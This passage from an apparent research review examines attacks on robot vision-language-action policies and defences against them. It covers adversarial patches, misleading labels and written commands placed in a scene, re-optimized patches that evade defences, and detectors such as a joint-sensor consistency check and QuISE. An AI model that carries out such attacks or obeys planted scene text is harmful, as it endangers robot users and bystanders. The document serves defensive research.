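| π0.5 | 97.2% | 21.4% | 19.7% | 43.3% | 2.2% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 0.9% | 35.0% |

All three VLA policies performed worse with an outdated external image than with none. They could not detect that the image was outdated, and acted on it. But π0 and π0.5 performed better with outdated wrist images than with none.

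These figures also suggest that switching off an attacked camera would be a poor defense. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 61.4% of Goal episodes and 48.2% of Long episodes with a patch in the wrist view, but with that view removed it succeeded in only 15.3% of episodes across the four suites. The experiments differ in other ways, but the gap is large. A policy always trained with two images is poorly prepared to work with one.

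*CoRe-VLA* (2026) gives another example of policies failing despite an intact camera. When the external camera was moved by 0.9 metres and the wrist view was unchanged, π0.5 succeeded in 13.8% of simulated episodes and OpenVLA-OFT in 5.9%. Reconstructing the external image as it would look from the usual position raised these rates to 71.5% and 55.1%, so most of the failures came from the unfamiliar external image.

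Contradictory views did less damage than stale or missing ones, and how much depended on the subject of the disagreement:

| Policy | Quantity | State | Existence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.7% | 66.4% | 53.3% | 46.5% |
| π0 | 69.6% | 67.9% | 47.1% | 47.2% |
| π0.5 | 79.2% | 74.3% | 56.8% | 52.5% |

The policies succeed in about half of the conflicts over position, but this may not mean that they resolve them. A policy that always followed the same camera, right or wrong, would also succeed about half the time if the tests altered each camera equally often. *LIBERO-VPro* also notes that a disagreement about quantity may leave the target's location unchanged, so the robot can succeed without resolving the disagreement.

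Memorized object positions also explain some of the successes. OpenVLA-OFT still completed 91.3% of episodes when a mask hid part or all of the target object, but only 4.3% when another object stood in the target's usual place. It had evidently learned where LIBERO's objects tend to be, and often reached for that location instead of the object. Success in LIBERO with one unreliable camera is therefore weak evidence that the policy is using the other camera.

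π0.5 tolerated the loss of the external view less well on a real Franka arm than in simulation, where it had kept a success rate of 43%. On a pick-and-place task, the arm succeeded in all ten trials normally, in none with the external image blacked out, in three when the target was hidden from the external camera but visible to the wrist camera, and in two when the external image was one planning cycle late. On a shorter task, moving a box to one side, it succeeded in ten, one, zero and ten trials under the same four conditions, in that order. Ten trials are too few to distinguish three successes from one, but a fall from ten to three or fewer is not chance.

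Policies differ in which camera they depend on more. LaWAM, for instance, depends mainly on its external camera and OpenVLA-OFT mainly on its wrist camera. Such differences could explain why published findings conflict. *FoveaVLA* (2026) cites several studies in which policies, including π0.5, reacted more strongly to disturbances of the wrist view, while *MaskVLA* (2026) describes a strong bias towards the main external camera. An engineer would have to test the particular policy before deciding which camera most needs protection.

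None of these works tests a program that compares two cameras during operation and raises an alarm. The results for missing views suggest that running the policy once with each camera alone and comparing the two actions would work badly, because policies that fail more than half the time with a single view would often produce conflicting actions when nothing is wrong. A useful check would probably have to compare something simpler, such as an object's position as estimated from each camera.

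### Does retraining make a policy neglect a camera?

Adversarial fine-tuning might change how much a policy uses each camera. Zhang, Yang and colleagues mention "view collapse" as a failure that adversarial training can cause in policies with several views, citing *Does Adversarial Training Improve Generalization in Multi-View VLAs?* by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen (2026). The name suggests that the policy comes to rely on one view and neglect the others. Such a policy would lose the benefit of a second camera and could fail badly if something blocked the view it relied on.

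The fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT shows no obvious weakness of this kind under attack. After training on attacked images of its own tasks, it succeeded on Goal in 97.0% of episodes with the external camera attacked, 96.2% with the wrist camera attacked and 96.2% with both. On Long, the rates were 86.8%, 90.8% and 85.2%. But these rates can't rule out view collapse, because once the encoder has learned to ignore a patch, the patch does little harm in either view, however heavily the policy depends on that view. Removing each camera in turn before and after the fine-tuning would measure that dependence directly.

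Retraining only the vision encoder, as Xu and colleagues do, leaves less room for collapse because the part of the policy that combines the views stays the same. Methods that retrain the whole policy lack this constraint unless engineers add one. *MaskVLA* offers a possible approach. It trains OpenVLA-OFT with the external view blacked out at random moments, which forces the policy to use the wrist view. However, this training simulates a blocked camera, and the policy would still have to learn how to handle an attacked one.

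### Comparing the image with the joints

An attacker can target a second camera in the same way as the first, but can't use a printed patch or text to change the joint sensors' readings. Those sensors independently measure the position of the robot's arm, which the camera image also shows.

Checking the camera's view of the robot's body against the robot's own sensors could help expose an attack, because patches tend to interfere with how the policy sees that body. In *LIBERO-VPro*, hiding the gripper from the cameras hurt all six policies more than hiding the target object or its destination. *VLA-Hijack* (2026) introduces an attack designed to disrupt the policy's view of the robot's body, and its optimized patches contain recognizable joints, metallic surfaces and grippers. EDPA patches contain similar shapes, although they weren't designed to.

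Jiahao Wang, Li and Xu (2026) built a defence on this in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. They found that patches distort the encoder's representation of the robot in two ways. A UADA patch creates robot-like features at the patch's location, as if a second arm were in the scene. A VLA-Hijack patch mainly suppresses the features where the real arm is. In both cases, the part of the image that the encoder represents as "robot" no longer matches where the robot must be.

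The program first works out where the robot should appear in the image. It picks points all over the surfaces of the wrist, palm and gripper in the manufacturer's 3D model. It then uses the measured joint angles to locate these points in the room, and the camera's known position and lens to locate them in the image. The image tiles that contain at least one point form the expected robot region, which is the reference for the whole test. RECLAIM makes a similar calculation, but only to avoid mistaking the arm for a patch.

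Next, the program estimates which tiles the policy's vision encoder represents as robot. Beforehand, Jiahao Wang and colleagues took 1,000 clean frames per LIBERO suite and sorted the encoder's descriptions of the tiles into two groups, those inside the expected region and those outside it. For each group they calculated the average description and how the descriptions normally vary. A new tile's score is

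robot-likeness = distance to background group − distance to robot group

The distances are squared Mahalanobis distances, which measure a deviation relative to the group's normal variation. With a single number per tile, the distance is the squared difference from the mean, divided by the variance. Suppose robot tiles average 10 with a variance of 4, and background tiles average 4 with a variance of 9. A tile with the value 9 has a distance of (9 − 4)² / 9 = 2.78 from the background group and (9 − 10)² / 4 = 0.25 from the robot group. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score of 2.53, so the tile looks like robot. A tile with the value 5 scores 0.11 − 6.25 = −6.14 and looks like background.

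A softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the most robot-like tiles. Finally, the program measures how far this weight lies from the expected region:

discrepancy = √ [ Σ weight × (distance to the nearest expected robot tile)² ]

Suppose 95% of the weight in a normal image lies inside the expected region and 5% lies two tiles away. The discrepancy is √(0.05 × 2²) = 0.45. If a patch eight tiles from the arm attracts 40% of the weight, the discrepancy rises to √(0.4 × 8²) = 5.1. A patch that erases the arm's features has a similar effect, because the weights must still add up to 1, so they move elsewhere.

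The program raises an alarm when the discrepancy exceeds a threshold. Jiahao Wang and colleagues set this threshold without using attack examples. They pasted patches of random noise into clean training images and chose a value that fewer than 5% of these images exceed, so that the program would tolerate an odd but harmless object on the table.

### What the check detects

Jiahao Wang and colleagues tested OpenVLA and π0 in LIBERO with patches they had optimized only on the Spatial suite. OpenVLA faced seven kinds of patch and π0 three. They added an unoptimized attack on each policy, which places a second robot arm in the scene. At the chosen thresholds, the program flagged these shares of the frames:

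| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA: attacked | OpenVLA: clean | π0: attacked | π0: clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.8% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| Goal | 99.5% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 0.7% |
| Long | 91.8% | 2.3% | 91.6% | 3.0% |
| Average | 97.8% | 1.7% | 93.8% | 0.9% |

They compared the new check with other detectors using AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For the seven patches on OpenVLA, the new check averaged between 0.990 and 0.999. Deep kNN, an older method that flags images whose features are unlike those of normal images, averaged between 0.942 and 0.994. On π0, Deep kNN was slightly better than the new check against all three patches, scoring at least 0.998 each time.

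The joint sensors help most in detecting the second robot arm. The arm looks natural, so detectors that search for odd textures or unusual features have little to detect. Deep kNN's AUROC was 0.781 on OpenVLA and 0.713 on π0, and two of the other detectors were close to chance on both policies. The consistency check reached 0.974 and 0.950 because the joint angles did not account for a second arm.

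Jiahao Wang and colleagues moved each patch through 50 positions and found that a patch right next to the gripper was only slightly harder to detect, even though the score depends on distance. When the patch was one to three tiles from the robot, OpenVLA's AUROC stayed at 0.993 or above except on Long, where it fell to 0.923 for VLA-Hijack. The lowest value for π0 was 0.902. Closeness may have little effect because a patch is several tiles wide, so part of it always extends further from the arm. The published distances start at one tile, so they do not cover a sticker on the arm itself.

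Changes in lighting and background hardly affected the separation between clean and attacked frames, with AUROC between 0.905 and 1.000. However, AUROC does not show whether a threshold set under the original conditions still works. If dim light raised every score by the same amount, AUROC would not change, but more clean frames would exceed the old threshold. The test does not include the false-alarm rate at that threshold, which an operator would need to know.

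A displaced camera also sets off the check, because the calculation still uses the camera's old position. For OpenVLA, the check detected a three-degree rotation with an AUROC of 0.849 and a five-degree rotation with an AUROC of 0.948. This is useful because policies perform badly when the camera is displaced, but an alarm alone cannot distinguish an attack from a displaced camera.

### Removing the patch's influence

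The program can also try to repair the image's representation. It calculates which tiles outside the expected robot region contribute most to the discrepancy, then blocks them one at a time inside the vision encoder, so that the other tiles can no longer draw information from them. It stops when the discrepancy falls below the threshold or when it has blocked a set maximum number of tiles. Averaging the published results over the four suites, with 100 episodes in each, gives:

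| Policy and attack | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, none | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenVLA, UADA | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% |
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% |
| OpenVLA, second arm | 4.0% | 60.3% |
| π0, none | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| π0, EDPA | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| π0, second arm | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The recovery ratio against UADA is 0.94, compared with RECLAIM's 0.77 against a different UADA patch. Task success without an attack does not fall measurably on either policy. EDPA is a poor test for π0 because its patches did little harm even without a defense. VLA-Hijack is a much better test, and the recovery ratio against it is 0.96.

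A real WidowX arm running OpenVLA had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. It succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with a UPA patch, and 16 of 20 with the patch and the defence. The program detected the attack in all 20 defended trials. The improvement from 5 to 16 is too large to be due to chance. The tests did not include the defended robot without a patch, so they don't show how often real lighting, cables and shadows cause false alarms.

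Jiahao Wang and colleagues call the method lightweight but don't report its delay in seconds. Detection should be fast, because it reuses features that the policy already computes and adds only some geometry and two distances per tile. The repair takes more computation. It runs the encoder on 16 noisy copies of the image, traces each pixel's effect back through the encoder, and then reruns the encoder after blocking each tile, so a patch that touches 20 tiles could require about 20 more runs. The large language model still runs only once, so the delay is probably far shorter than the six seconds that RECLAIM's full comparison takes, but it would recur at every query while the patch was in view.

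The check can detect only attacks that disturb the policy's internal representation of the robot arm. Jiahao Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a patch designed for a particular task might change how the policy perceives an object and leave the arm's representation intact. A box labeled with the wrong name would presumably go undetected for the same reason. Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks using patches designed to evade the check. The method requires a calibrated camera and trustworthy joint readings. The published procedure covers a single camera image and doesn't explain how to combine alarms from an external camera and a wrist camera. No experiment here used depth or touch readings as a further check.

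### How often a false alarm interrupts the robot

A false-alarm rate of one or two per cent sounds low, but a robot runs the check again and again. If errors are independent,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − rate per check)^(number of checks)

At 0.4% per step, close to the lower rate that Horiba and colleagues measured for their detector, an episode of 300 steps has a 1 − 0.996³⁰⁰ = 70% chance of at least one false alarm. The policy's action chunks matter here as well. A policy that executes eight actions per query needs only 38 checks for the same 300 steps:

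| False alarms per check | 300 checks | 38 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 70% | 14% |
| 0.9% (π0's average above) | 93% | 29% |
| 1.7% (OpenVLA's average above) | 99% | 48% |

Attacks are presumably rare, which makes the alarms even harder to interpret. If someone attacks one episode in 1,000 and 70% of the others contain a false alarm, an operator will see about 700 false alarms for each real one.

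The harm from false alarms depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Blocking a few tiles for one step barely affects performance, as the unchanged clean success rates show, but a robot that stopped and called for help each time would be useless. To limit false alarms to 5% of 300-step episodes, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.017% per check, or one in 5,800. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 17,500 independent clean checks with no false alarms. Jiahao Wang and colleagues used 280 clean frames per suite to compare the detectors.

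Requiring two alarms in a row adds little delay but may not filter out many false alarms, because consecutive camera images are nearly identical. Whatever causes a false alarm in one frame, such as a reflection on the gripper, will often cause another in the next. If errors were independent at a rate of 0.4% per step, about 70% of 300-step episodes would contain a false alarm, but only about 0.5% would contain two in a row. If false alarms came in bursts of ten steps, the same rate would affect only about 11% of episodes, but nearly all of those bursts would pass the two-in-a-row rule. The comparison of detectors sampled seven frames from each episode, too few to show how false alarms cluster. To find out, an operator would need recordings of whole episodes, preferably from the room where the robot will work.

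## How can a robot be kept from obeying misleading text?

Misleading scene text works even though the model reads it correctly, unlike an adversarial patch, which makes the model perceive something that isn't there. If a robot takes a bowl for a cup because someone stuck the word "cup" on it, the model has given the word too much weight, and training a policy to ignore noisy patterns may not correct this.

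Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tested whether the look of the words or their meaning does the damage. They took 600 photographs with misleading text, each paired with a question about the photograph, and altered only the area around the text. Five of their alterations left the words readable: a mild blur, lower contrast, a different typeface, a slight rotation and a smaller size. Five others changed or removed the meaning, for instance by writing "object" instead of "pen", substituting random letters or deleting the text. Two vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, achieved these average accuracies:

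| Photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Without misleading text | 88.9% |
| With misleading text | 57.1% |
| Text with a changed appearance | 64.6% |
| Text with a changed meaning | 86.6% |

Changing the appearance recovered 24% of the lost accuracy, and changing the meaning recovered 93%.

Blurring can still work if it is strong enough. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used a text detector to find the words in a photograph and blurred them so heavily that they became unreadable, which amounts to deleting them. Across five versions of CLIP, this raised average accuracy on photographs with false labels from 52% to 77%, compared with 81% on the same kind of photographs without labels.

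### False labels

Most of the evidence on misleading text concerns false labels, which cause a model to misidentify objects, rather than written commands, which change the actions it selects.

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,162 objects next to sticky notes with unrelated handwritten words, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". The collection was the largest of its kind when it appeared. They tested whether 99 image-text models matched each picture to the object's name or to the word on the note. Accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on average than on the same photographs with the writing covered up. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99% to 34%, which is worse than guessing. SigLIP models, the family that OpenVLA uses for one of its two encoders, did better. The eleven trained on a collection called WebLI chose correctly in 81% to 90% of cases.

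Newer models that combine an encoder with a large language model often cope better with sticky notes. In tests by Lu, Yin and Huang, Qwen2.5-VL was correct on 89.7% of the *SCAM* photographs, LLaVA-OneVision on 92.9% and GPT-4.1-mini on 99.1%, so the average loss of 26 points overstates the danger for these models. But when a model had composed the text to suit each image, their accuracy was only 17.1%, 11.3% and 54.8%, respectively.

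In Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated homes, stickers with false labels made a robot fetch the wrong object. The robot's task was to find an object, pick it up and take it to a given place. Without an attack, it completed only 10 of 1,199 episodes and got as far as the final placement in another 49. The researchers attacked only those 59 episodes, putting each sticker near the robot's route and closer to its starting point than the real object.

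The robot used CLIP to score how well each detected object matched the request, and accepted any score of at least 0.28. Ordinary objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, and the correct object scored between 0.28 and 0.30. The stickers that fooled the robot scored in the same range as the correct object, so any threshold that excluded them would also have excluded that object. The robot stored the label in a three-dimensional map and relied on the map from then on. In several episodes it explored for some seconds before returning to the sticker.

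In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three, it picked up a knife in front of the sticker. The robot placed the wrong item at the destination in seven of the 40 episodes. In the other 33, it carried the item there but failed to place it, as it had also failed to do without an attack.

The simulator counts a grasp as successful whenever the gripper is close enough and doesn't model contact. A real gripper might not be able to lift a flat sticker off a table, so the three knives are perhaps the more realistic warning.

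### Written commands

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed written commands in the scene. In one example, a driving system stopped for pedestrians despite a sign that read "Proceed", but drove on when the sign showed the same word in different colours. CHAI therefore searches for effective words, then for an effective colour, typeface, size and position, and tests each sign on several images of the scene. The attacker must be able to query the model and must know its task and standing instructions, but doesn't need to know its parameters.

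The CHAI attack succeeded in up to 72.8% of cases against a simulated drone choosing where to land, 81.8% against the driving system DriveLM and 95.5% against CloudTrack, which identifies objects from the air. It succeeded in at least 87% of cases against a real robotic car. CloudTrack matches objects to a description, so misleading text presumably acts more like a label than a command in that system.

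The importance of colour seems to conflict with the finding that changing a text's appearance is a poor defence. Both can hold if most misleading text works in many styles but a command that contradicts the scene works only in a few. Altering the colours of every sign might then disrupt some of CHAI's attacks, though the published experiments don't test this.

Text can also slow a robot down, even without a false label or a direct order. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) composed signs that make a model reason at length before it answers, for instance by combining a calculation, a moral dilemma and a request for pseudocode. The most effective sign made one model take 6.96 times as long, and a printed sign still caused a slowdown of up to 4.74 times. Such signs should not slow OpenVLA, which always outputs seven tokens per action,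 but they could slow a robot that writes out a plan first.

### Are VLA policies vulnerable too?

None of the robots in these experiments ran a VLA policy. The household robot was modular, and the drones and cars used other software to turn a vision-language model's text answers into movement. Iranmanesh and Liu argue that OpenVLA has the same weakness because its SigLIP encoder is also susceptible to misleading text. This is plausible, but tests of an encoder alone don't reliably predict how the complete model will behave.

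Westerhoff and colleagues replaced the vision encoder in LLaVA, an open vision-language model, with one that was less easily misled by written words, but the new LLaVA did no better on *SCAM* than the original. The language model also matters, since a LLaVA with seven billion parameters lost 39 points and one with 34 billion lost 14, although both used the same vision encoder. OpenVLA has seven billion parameters, but it also has a second encoder, DINOv2, which learned from images without captions and so is less likely to connect the word "cup" with a cup. Training on robot recordings may or may not weaken that connection further.

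*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which text added to the instruction at the start of an episode continued to affect the robot's actions as the scene changed. Language can therefore steer these policies, at least when it is part of the typed instruction. This is some indirect evidence about how they respond to text in the scene.

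Policies sometimes make little use of the instruction. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of 50 episodes on LIBERO's Object suite with a blank instruction, because the scene made the task obvious. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on Goal, where the scene leaves the task more open. Text in the scene may likewise matter most when several objects or actions seem equally suitable, but this is a guess, since words in a camera image enter the policy by a different route than the instruction.

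A direct test would be easy to run. Engineers could give the policy a choice of two similar objects, put a false label on one, and count how often it picks each. They would also need trials with an unrelated word on the label, because any new object in the scene may reduce success.

### Replacing the words with irrelevant ones

QuISE, the defence by Lu, Yin and Huang, treats the vision-language model as a black box and only edits its input. It works as follows:

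1. The model reads all the text in the image, and a separate text detector locates it.
2. The model selects the pieces of text that might influence its answer to the current question.
3. QuISE removes these and chooses two replacement words for each from a fixed list of abstract terms. The model has to judge each replacement irrelevant to both the question and the image.
4. QuISE makes two edited images, one with each set of replacements, and asks the model the original question about both.
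5. If the two answers agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer for the unedited image.

Suppose a robot asks a model to identify a bowl with a "cup" sticker. The model answers "cup" for the original image. If two edited images each replace "cup" with a different abstract word, the model has only the object's shape to go by and probably answers "bowl" both times, so QuISE returns "bowl".

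The replacements have to be irrelevant to the question because a relevant word can mislead the model again. If the question is about the colour of a cloth, replacing "red" with "green" suggests another wrong colour. In a separate comparison on 1,810 images, results differed by 10 to 12 points depending on whether the replacement suited the image when the word was relevant to the question, but hardly differed when it was irrelevant.

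The main tests used 8,558 attacked images for each model. The table gives accuracy without and with QuISE:

| Model | Real sticky notes | All attacks | Attack-induced errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.7% → 98.6% | 46.8% → 78.0% | 73.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 92.9% → 98.7% | 43.8% → 73.3% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5 | 78.7% → 95.6% | 33.2% → 63.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% → 99.7% | 72.7% → 85.8% | 67.9% |

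QuISE turned only 0.5% to 1.1% of the model's correct answers under attack into wrong ones. However, more than half of the attacked images came from the set with text composed by a model. Burbano and colleagues say that attack places its text in a white space at the top or bottom of the picture, which a sticker in a kitchen can't reproduce. The sticky notes are closer to what a robot would encounter, and the gains on those images are between 0.6 and 17 points.

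Telling the model to be careful works much less well. Asking it to inspect suspicious text before answering corrected 19% to 29% of the errors but made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong. Westerhoff and colleagues found that adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question made almost no difference.

QuISE's main drawback is that it lowers performance on tasks that require reading. On two collections of questions about text in photographs, with no attack, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal score when using QuISE. It kept only 40% when QuISE used a single edited image and so couldn't check for agreement. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it improved results against attacks by 0.9 to 2.5 points, depending on the model, but kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of the reading score. In 9,006 tests with questions that didn't involve text, QuISE never made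 a correct answer wrong.

Lu, Yin and Huang give no running times and did not test a robot. Whenever QuISE edits an image, it queries the model at least six times (to read the text, select from it, judge the replacements and answer three times) and also runs programs to locate, erase and redraw the words. Doing this for every camera image would probably be too slow, but a robot could take the time to do it once before deciding which object to fetch.

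A VLA policy would also need a second model to identify which words might influence it, because the policy itself outputs only movements. Comparing the movements produced from two edited images would require a tolerance, as in CertVLA, and the edits would have to follow the label as the camera moves.

### Switching off the parts of CLIP that read

Dyslexify changes the encoder, CLIP, instead of the image. CLIP processes an image in layers, each with several attention heads, which are small units that move information between parts of the image. It summarizes the whole image in an extra token, the class token, and compares that summary with candidate labels. Hufe and colleagues found that a few heads, all in the second half of the network, carry most of the information about written words to the class token.

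To find them, they added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

score of a head = attention from the class token to tiles with text / attention from the class token to all tiles

If a head gives four tiles attention of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the last two tiles contain text, its score for that image is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Dyslexify goes through the heads from highest score to lowest, sets each one's contribution to the class token to zero, and keeps the change if accuracy on falsely labelled images improves. It stops when accuracy on ordinary images would fall by one percentage point, or when too many heads in a row bring no improvement. Dyslexify switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of the five CLIP models and between 24 and 29 in each of the others.

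The procedure requires no training and adds no delay when the model runs. On ImageNet-100 photographs with false labels, it raised average accuracy across the five models from 52% to 72%, with gains of up to 22 points. On 1,000 images with handwritten notes, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. On ordinary photographs, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points for ImageNet-100 and at most 1.7 points for any of the three collections, with the largest drop in recognizing types of aircraft.

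Heavy blurring was more effective than Dyslexify on all five models, averaging 77% to Dyslexify's 72%, and reduced performance on ordinary photographs just as little. However, it requires running a text detector on every image.

Dyslexify also makes CLIP worse at reading. When CLIP had to match a picture of a word to the right word, its accuracy dropped by 9 to 31 percentage points. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0% when choosing from a short list. Hufe and colleagues advise against using the modified models where reading is useful.

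Hufe and colleagues report no tests of Dyslexify in a robot policy, and it may not protect one much, because it protects only the class token, while OpenVLA's language model receives a description of every tile. They acknowledge that written information can still reach a larger model through the tiles. Dyslexify would suit the modular household robot better, since that robot relied on CLIP's overall score for each object. But Iranmanesh and Liu point out that resisting most labels isn't enough for that robot, because a single wrong entry in the map misdirects the rest of the episode.

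### Fetching the vinegar

Suppose someone asks a robot for the bottle labelled "vinegar". A shelf holds three bottles of the same shape, containing vinegar, rice wine and window cleaner. An attacker has put a "vinegar" sticker on the window cleaner.

If the robot's software deletes all text, it removes the real label along with the sticker. The robot then has to guess among three similar bottles and will be wrong two times out of three, with or without an attacker. If the robot trusts all text, it always succeeds when there is no attack, but during an attack it sees two bottles marked "vinegar" and may well take the one it sees first.

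Editing only the text that matters for the task doesn't resolve this. QuISE would presumably replace both "vinegar" labels, since both affect the answer. If the model then makes the same guess from the bottles' appearance both times, QuISE returns that guess, even if the original answer was right. If the guesses differ, it returns the original answer, which may be the window cleaner. This may also be why QuISE loses a fifth of the score on reading tasks. The method can test whether an answer depends on text, but not whether the text is true. It works for the bowl with the "cup" sticker because the bowl's shape shows what it is.

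Commands are easier to separate from useful text in this task. The robot needs to read names on bottles but never needs to follow a note on the shelf, so its designers could have it accept instructions only from the user. CHAI's results show that current models don't follow such a rule reliably. The rule would also be too strict for a self-driving car, which has to obey some of the signs it passes.

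The robot could ask the user which bottle to take. This should work well when two bottles have the same name, especially if the user gets a photograph of both. Asking only in such cases would be little trouble for the user, but a robot that asked about every label would hardly be useful. The robot also has to detect that something is wrong. If the real vinegar is hidden behind another bottle, the robot sees only one label with the right word, so nothing prompts it to ask. None of these studies measured how often a robot would have to ask, or how many mistakes that would prevent.

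Checking the object by other means needs no person. Iranmanesh and Liu propose three such checks for their robot but test none of them:

- Confirm a label from several viewpoints before storing it in the map. This would catch a word that happened to be visible behind another object, but a sticker that is readable from every side would pass.
- Score the object again just before grasping it. This would help if the map were out of date. In their successful attacks, however, the sticker was still in view when the robot grasped, so the same version of CLIP would probably have made the same mistake again.
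- Treat any object with printed text on it as doubtful until a second check confirms it. This is the most promising of the three for an object such as a cup, which the robot's original detector can recognize without reading. For the vinegar, it would flag the genuine label as well, and the detector may only be able to confirm that the object is a bottle.

The second check therefore has to use something other than the word on the label. Weighing the bottle would hardly distinguish vinegar from window cleaner. A barcode identifies the product, but an attacker who can print a label can also print a barcode. The robot's own record of where it last put the vinegar is harder to fake, because the attacker would have to move the bottles as well as relabel them. If someone puts the vinegar back in a different place, that record will be wrong, and the robot should probably ask a person.

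## What happens when the attacker adapts or uses a different kind of attack?

Most results so far come from fixed attacks, which reuse a patch made against the undefended policy. An attacker who learns of the defence can make a new patch or choose a kind of attack that the defence was not designed to stop.

### Why an old patch flatters a defence

Fine-tuning changes the vision encoder's weights, so a patch made for the old encoder no longer matches the new one. This mismatch can protect the robot from the old patch even if the new encoder is just as easy to attack with a patch made for it.

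A toy encoder with a two-pixel patch shows how. Suppose the patch shifts the encoder's output by

shift = a × first pixel + b × second pixel

and the attacker can set each pixel anywhere between −1 and 1. If the original encoder has a = 3 and b = −1, the worst patch is (1, −1), which causes a shift of 4. Fine-tuning might change the encoder to a = 2 and b = 2. The old patch now causes a shift of 2 − 2 = 0, so the defence looks perfect, yet the patch (1, 1) causes a shift of 4, as large as before. If fine-tuning had produced a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the old patch would also cause no shift, but no patch at all could cause one larger than 1. Only a new search against each encoder reveals which of them is robust.

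Tests of a defence differ in how much the attacker knows and does:

- With a reused patch, the attacker ignores the defence. Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM this way.
- With a re-optimized patch, the attacker has the defended policy's parameters and repeats the original search against them.
- With a detector-aware patch, the attacker also knows the program that raises the alarm and searches for a pattern that does damage without triggering it.
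- In an attack designed for the defence, the attacker looks for an assumption the defence depends on and chooses a goal that violates it.

Even a thorough search for attacks gives only an upper limit on robustness. If a robot succeeds in 80% of episodes under the strongest patch researchers found, a better search might find a patch that lowers the rate further.

### Re-optimizing EDPA patches

Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of reused and re-optimized patches. They repeated the EDPA search against each defended version of OpenVLA-OFT, using the same 50,000 steps as for the undefended policy, and attacked both cameras at once. Without a patch, the undefended policy succeeds in 97.2% of Goal episodes and 93.2% of Long episodes.

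| Defence | Goal: reused patch | Goal: re-optimized | Long: reused patch | Long: re-optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the task itself | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |
| Transfer from Spatial and Object | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Transfer from Spatial only | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |

When the attacker adapts the patch, the recovery ratio for task-specific fine-tuning falls from 0.99 to 0.84 on Goal and from 0.90 to 0.41 on Long. The defence still helps a great deal, but on Long more than half of its apparent protection came from the patch being out of date. Transfer scores slightly higher than task-specific fine-tuning on Long, but the difference is within the margin of error for 500 episodes each.

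Errors accumulate over the several stages of a Long task, but that alone is unlikely to explain why success drops so much more on Long than on Goal. Under the re-optimized patch, the fine-tuned policy keeps 89% of its normal success on Goal and 47% on Long. If each stage of a Long task were as hard as a whole Goal task, and the stages failed independently, a Long task would need about six stages to produce that gap, which is probably more than these tasks contain. An early error may leave the robot in a position that makes later stages harder, or the Long policy's encoder may be easier to attack.

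These figures may still be too favourable, because the researchers optimized the external-camera and wrist-camera patches separately, then showed both together. A joint search could find two patterns that reinforce each other.

### Re-optimizing attacks on attention

SARF and APFT, the two methods that also train the policy's attention, seem to remain almost as effective when the attacker re-optimizes the patch. Their failure rates of 28.6% and 25.9% were measured with patches re-optimized against the trained encoders, and are only about five and three percentage points higher than without a patch. For APFT, Yin and Zhang gave the attacker direct access to the encoder's gradients, which show how each change to the patch would affect the encoder.

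A patch of random noise caused a 24.1% failure rate under APFT, so the attacker gained less than two percentage points from full knowledge of the encoder. Either APFT removes nearly all of the weakness or the search failed to find what remains. Searches can fail because some defences make gradients misleading without making the model robust. Yin and Zhang themselves mention this problem, which is called gradient obfuscation.

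One way to tell these explanations apart is to enlarge the patch until the defence has to fail. Yin and Zhang varied the patch size but report results only for the undefended policy, which failed in 70% to 80% of episodes when the patch covered 2% of the image and in every episode at 5%. If a much larger patch also had no effect on the APFT policy, the search would be at fault. If failures rose steadily with patch size, the 25.9% would be more believable.

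The attacker's goal also suited the defence, because a VASA search mainly tries to draw the policy's attention to the patch, and APFT trains the encoder to resist this using patches from VASA. An attacker who re-optimized a UADA patch would target the robot's actions directly and might get around the defence. Yin and Zhang tested UADA, UPA and EDPA patches, with failure rates of about 25%, but they describe re-optimization only for VASA.

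The evidence from real robots is weaker still. Zhang, Yin and colleagues used the same printed patch with and without SARF, so the attacker had not adapted it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues state that their patches target the original policy unless otherwise noted, and they note no exception for their physical trials. *VLAGuard* doesn't make clear which kind of patch its 500 trials with APFT used.

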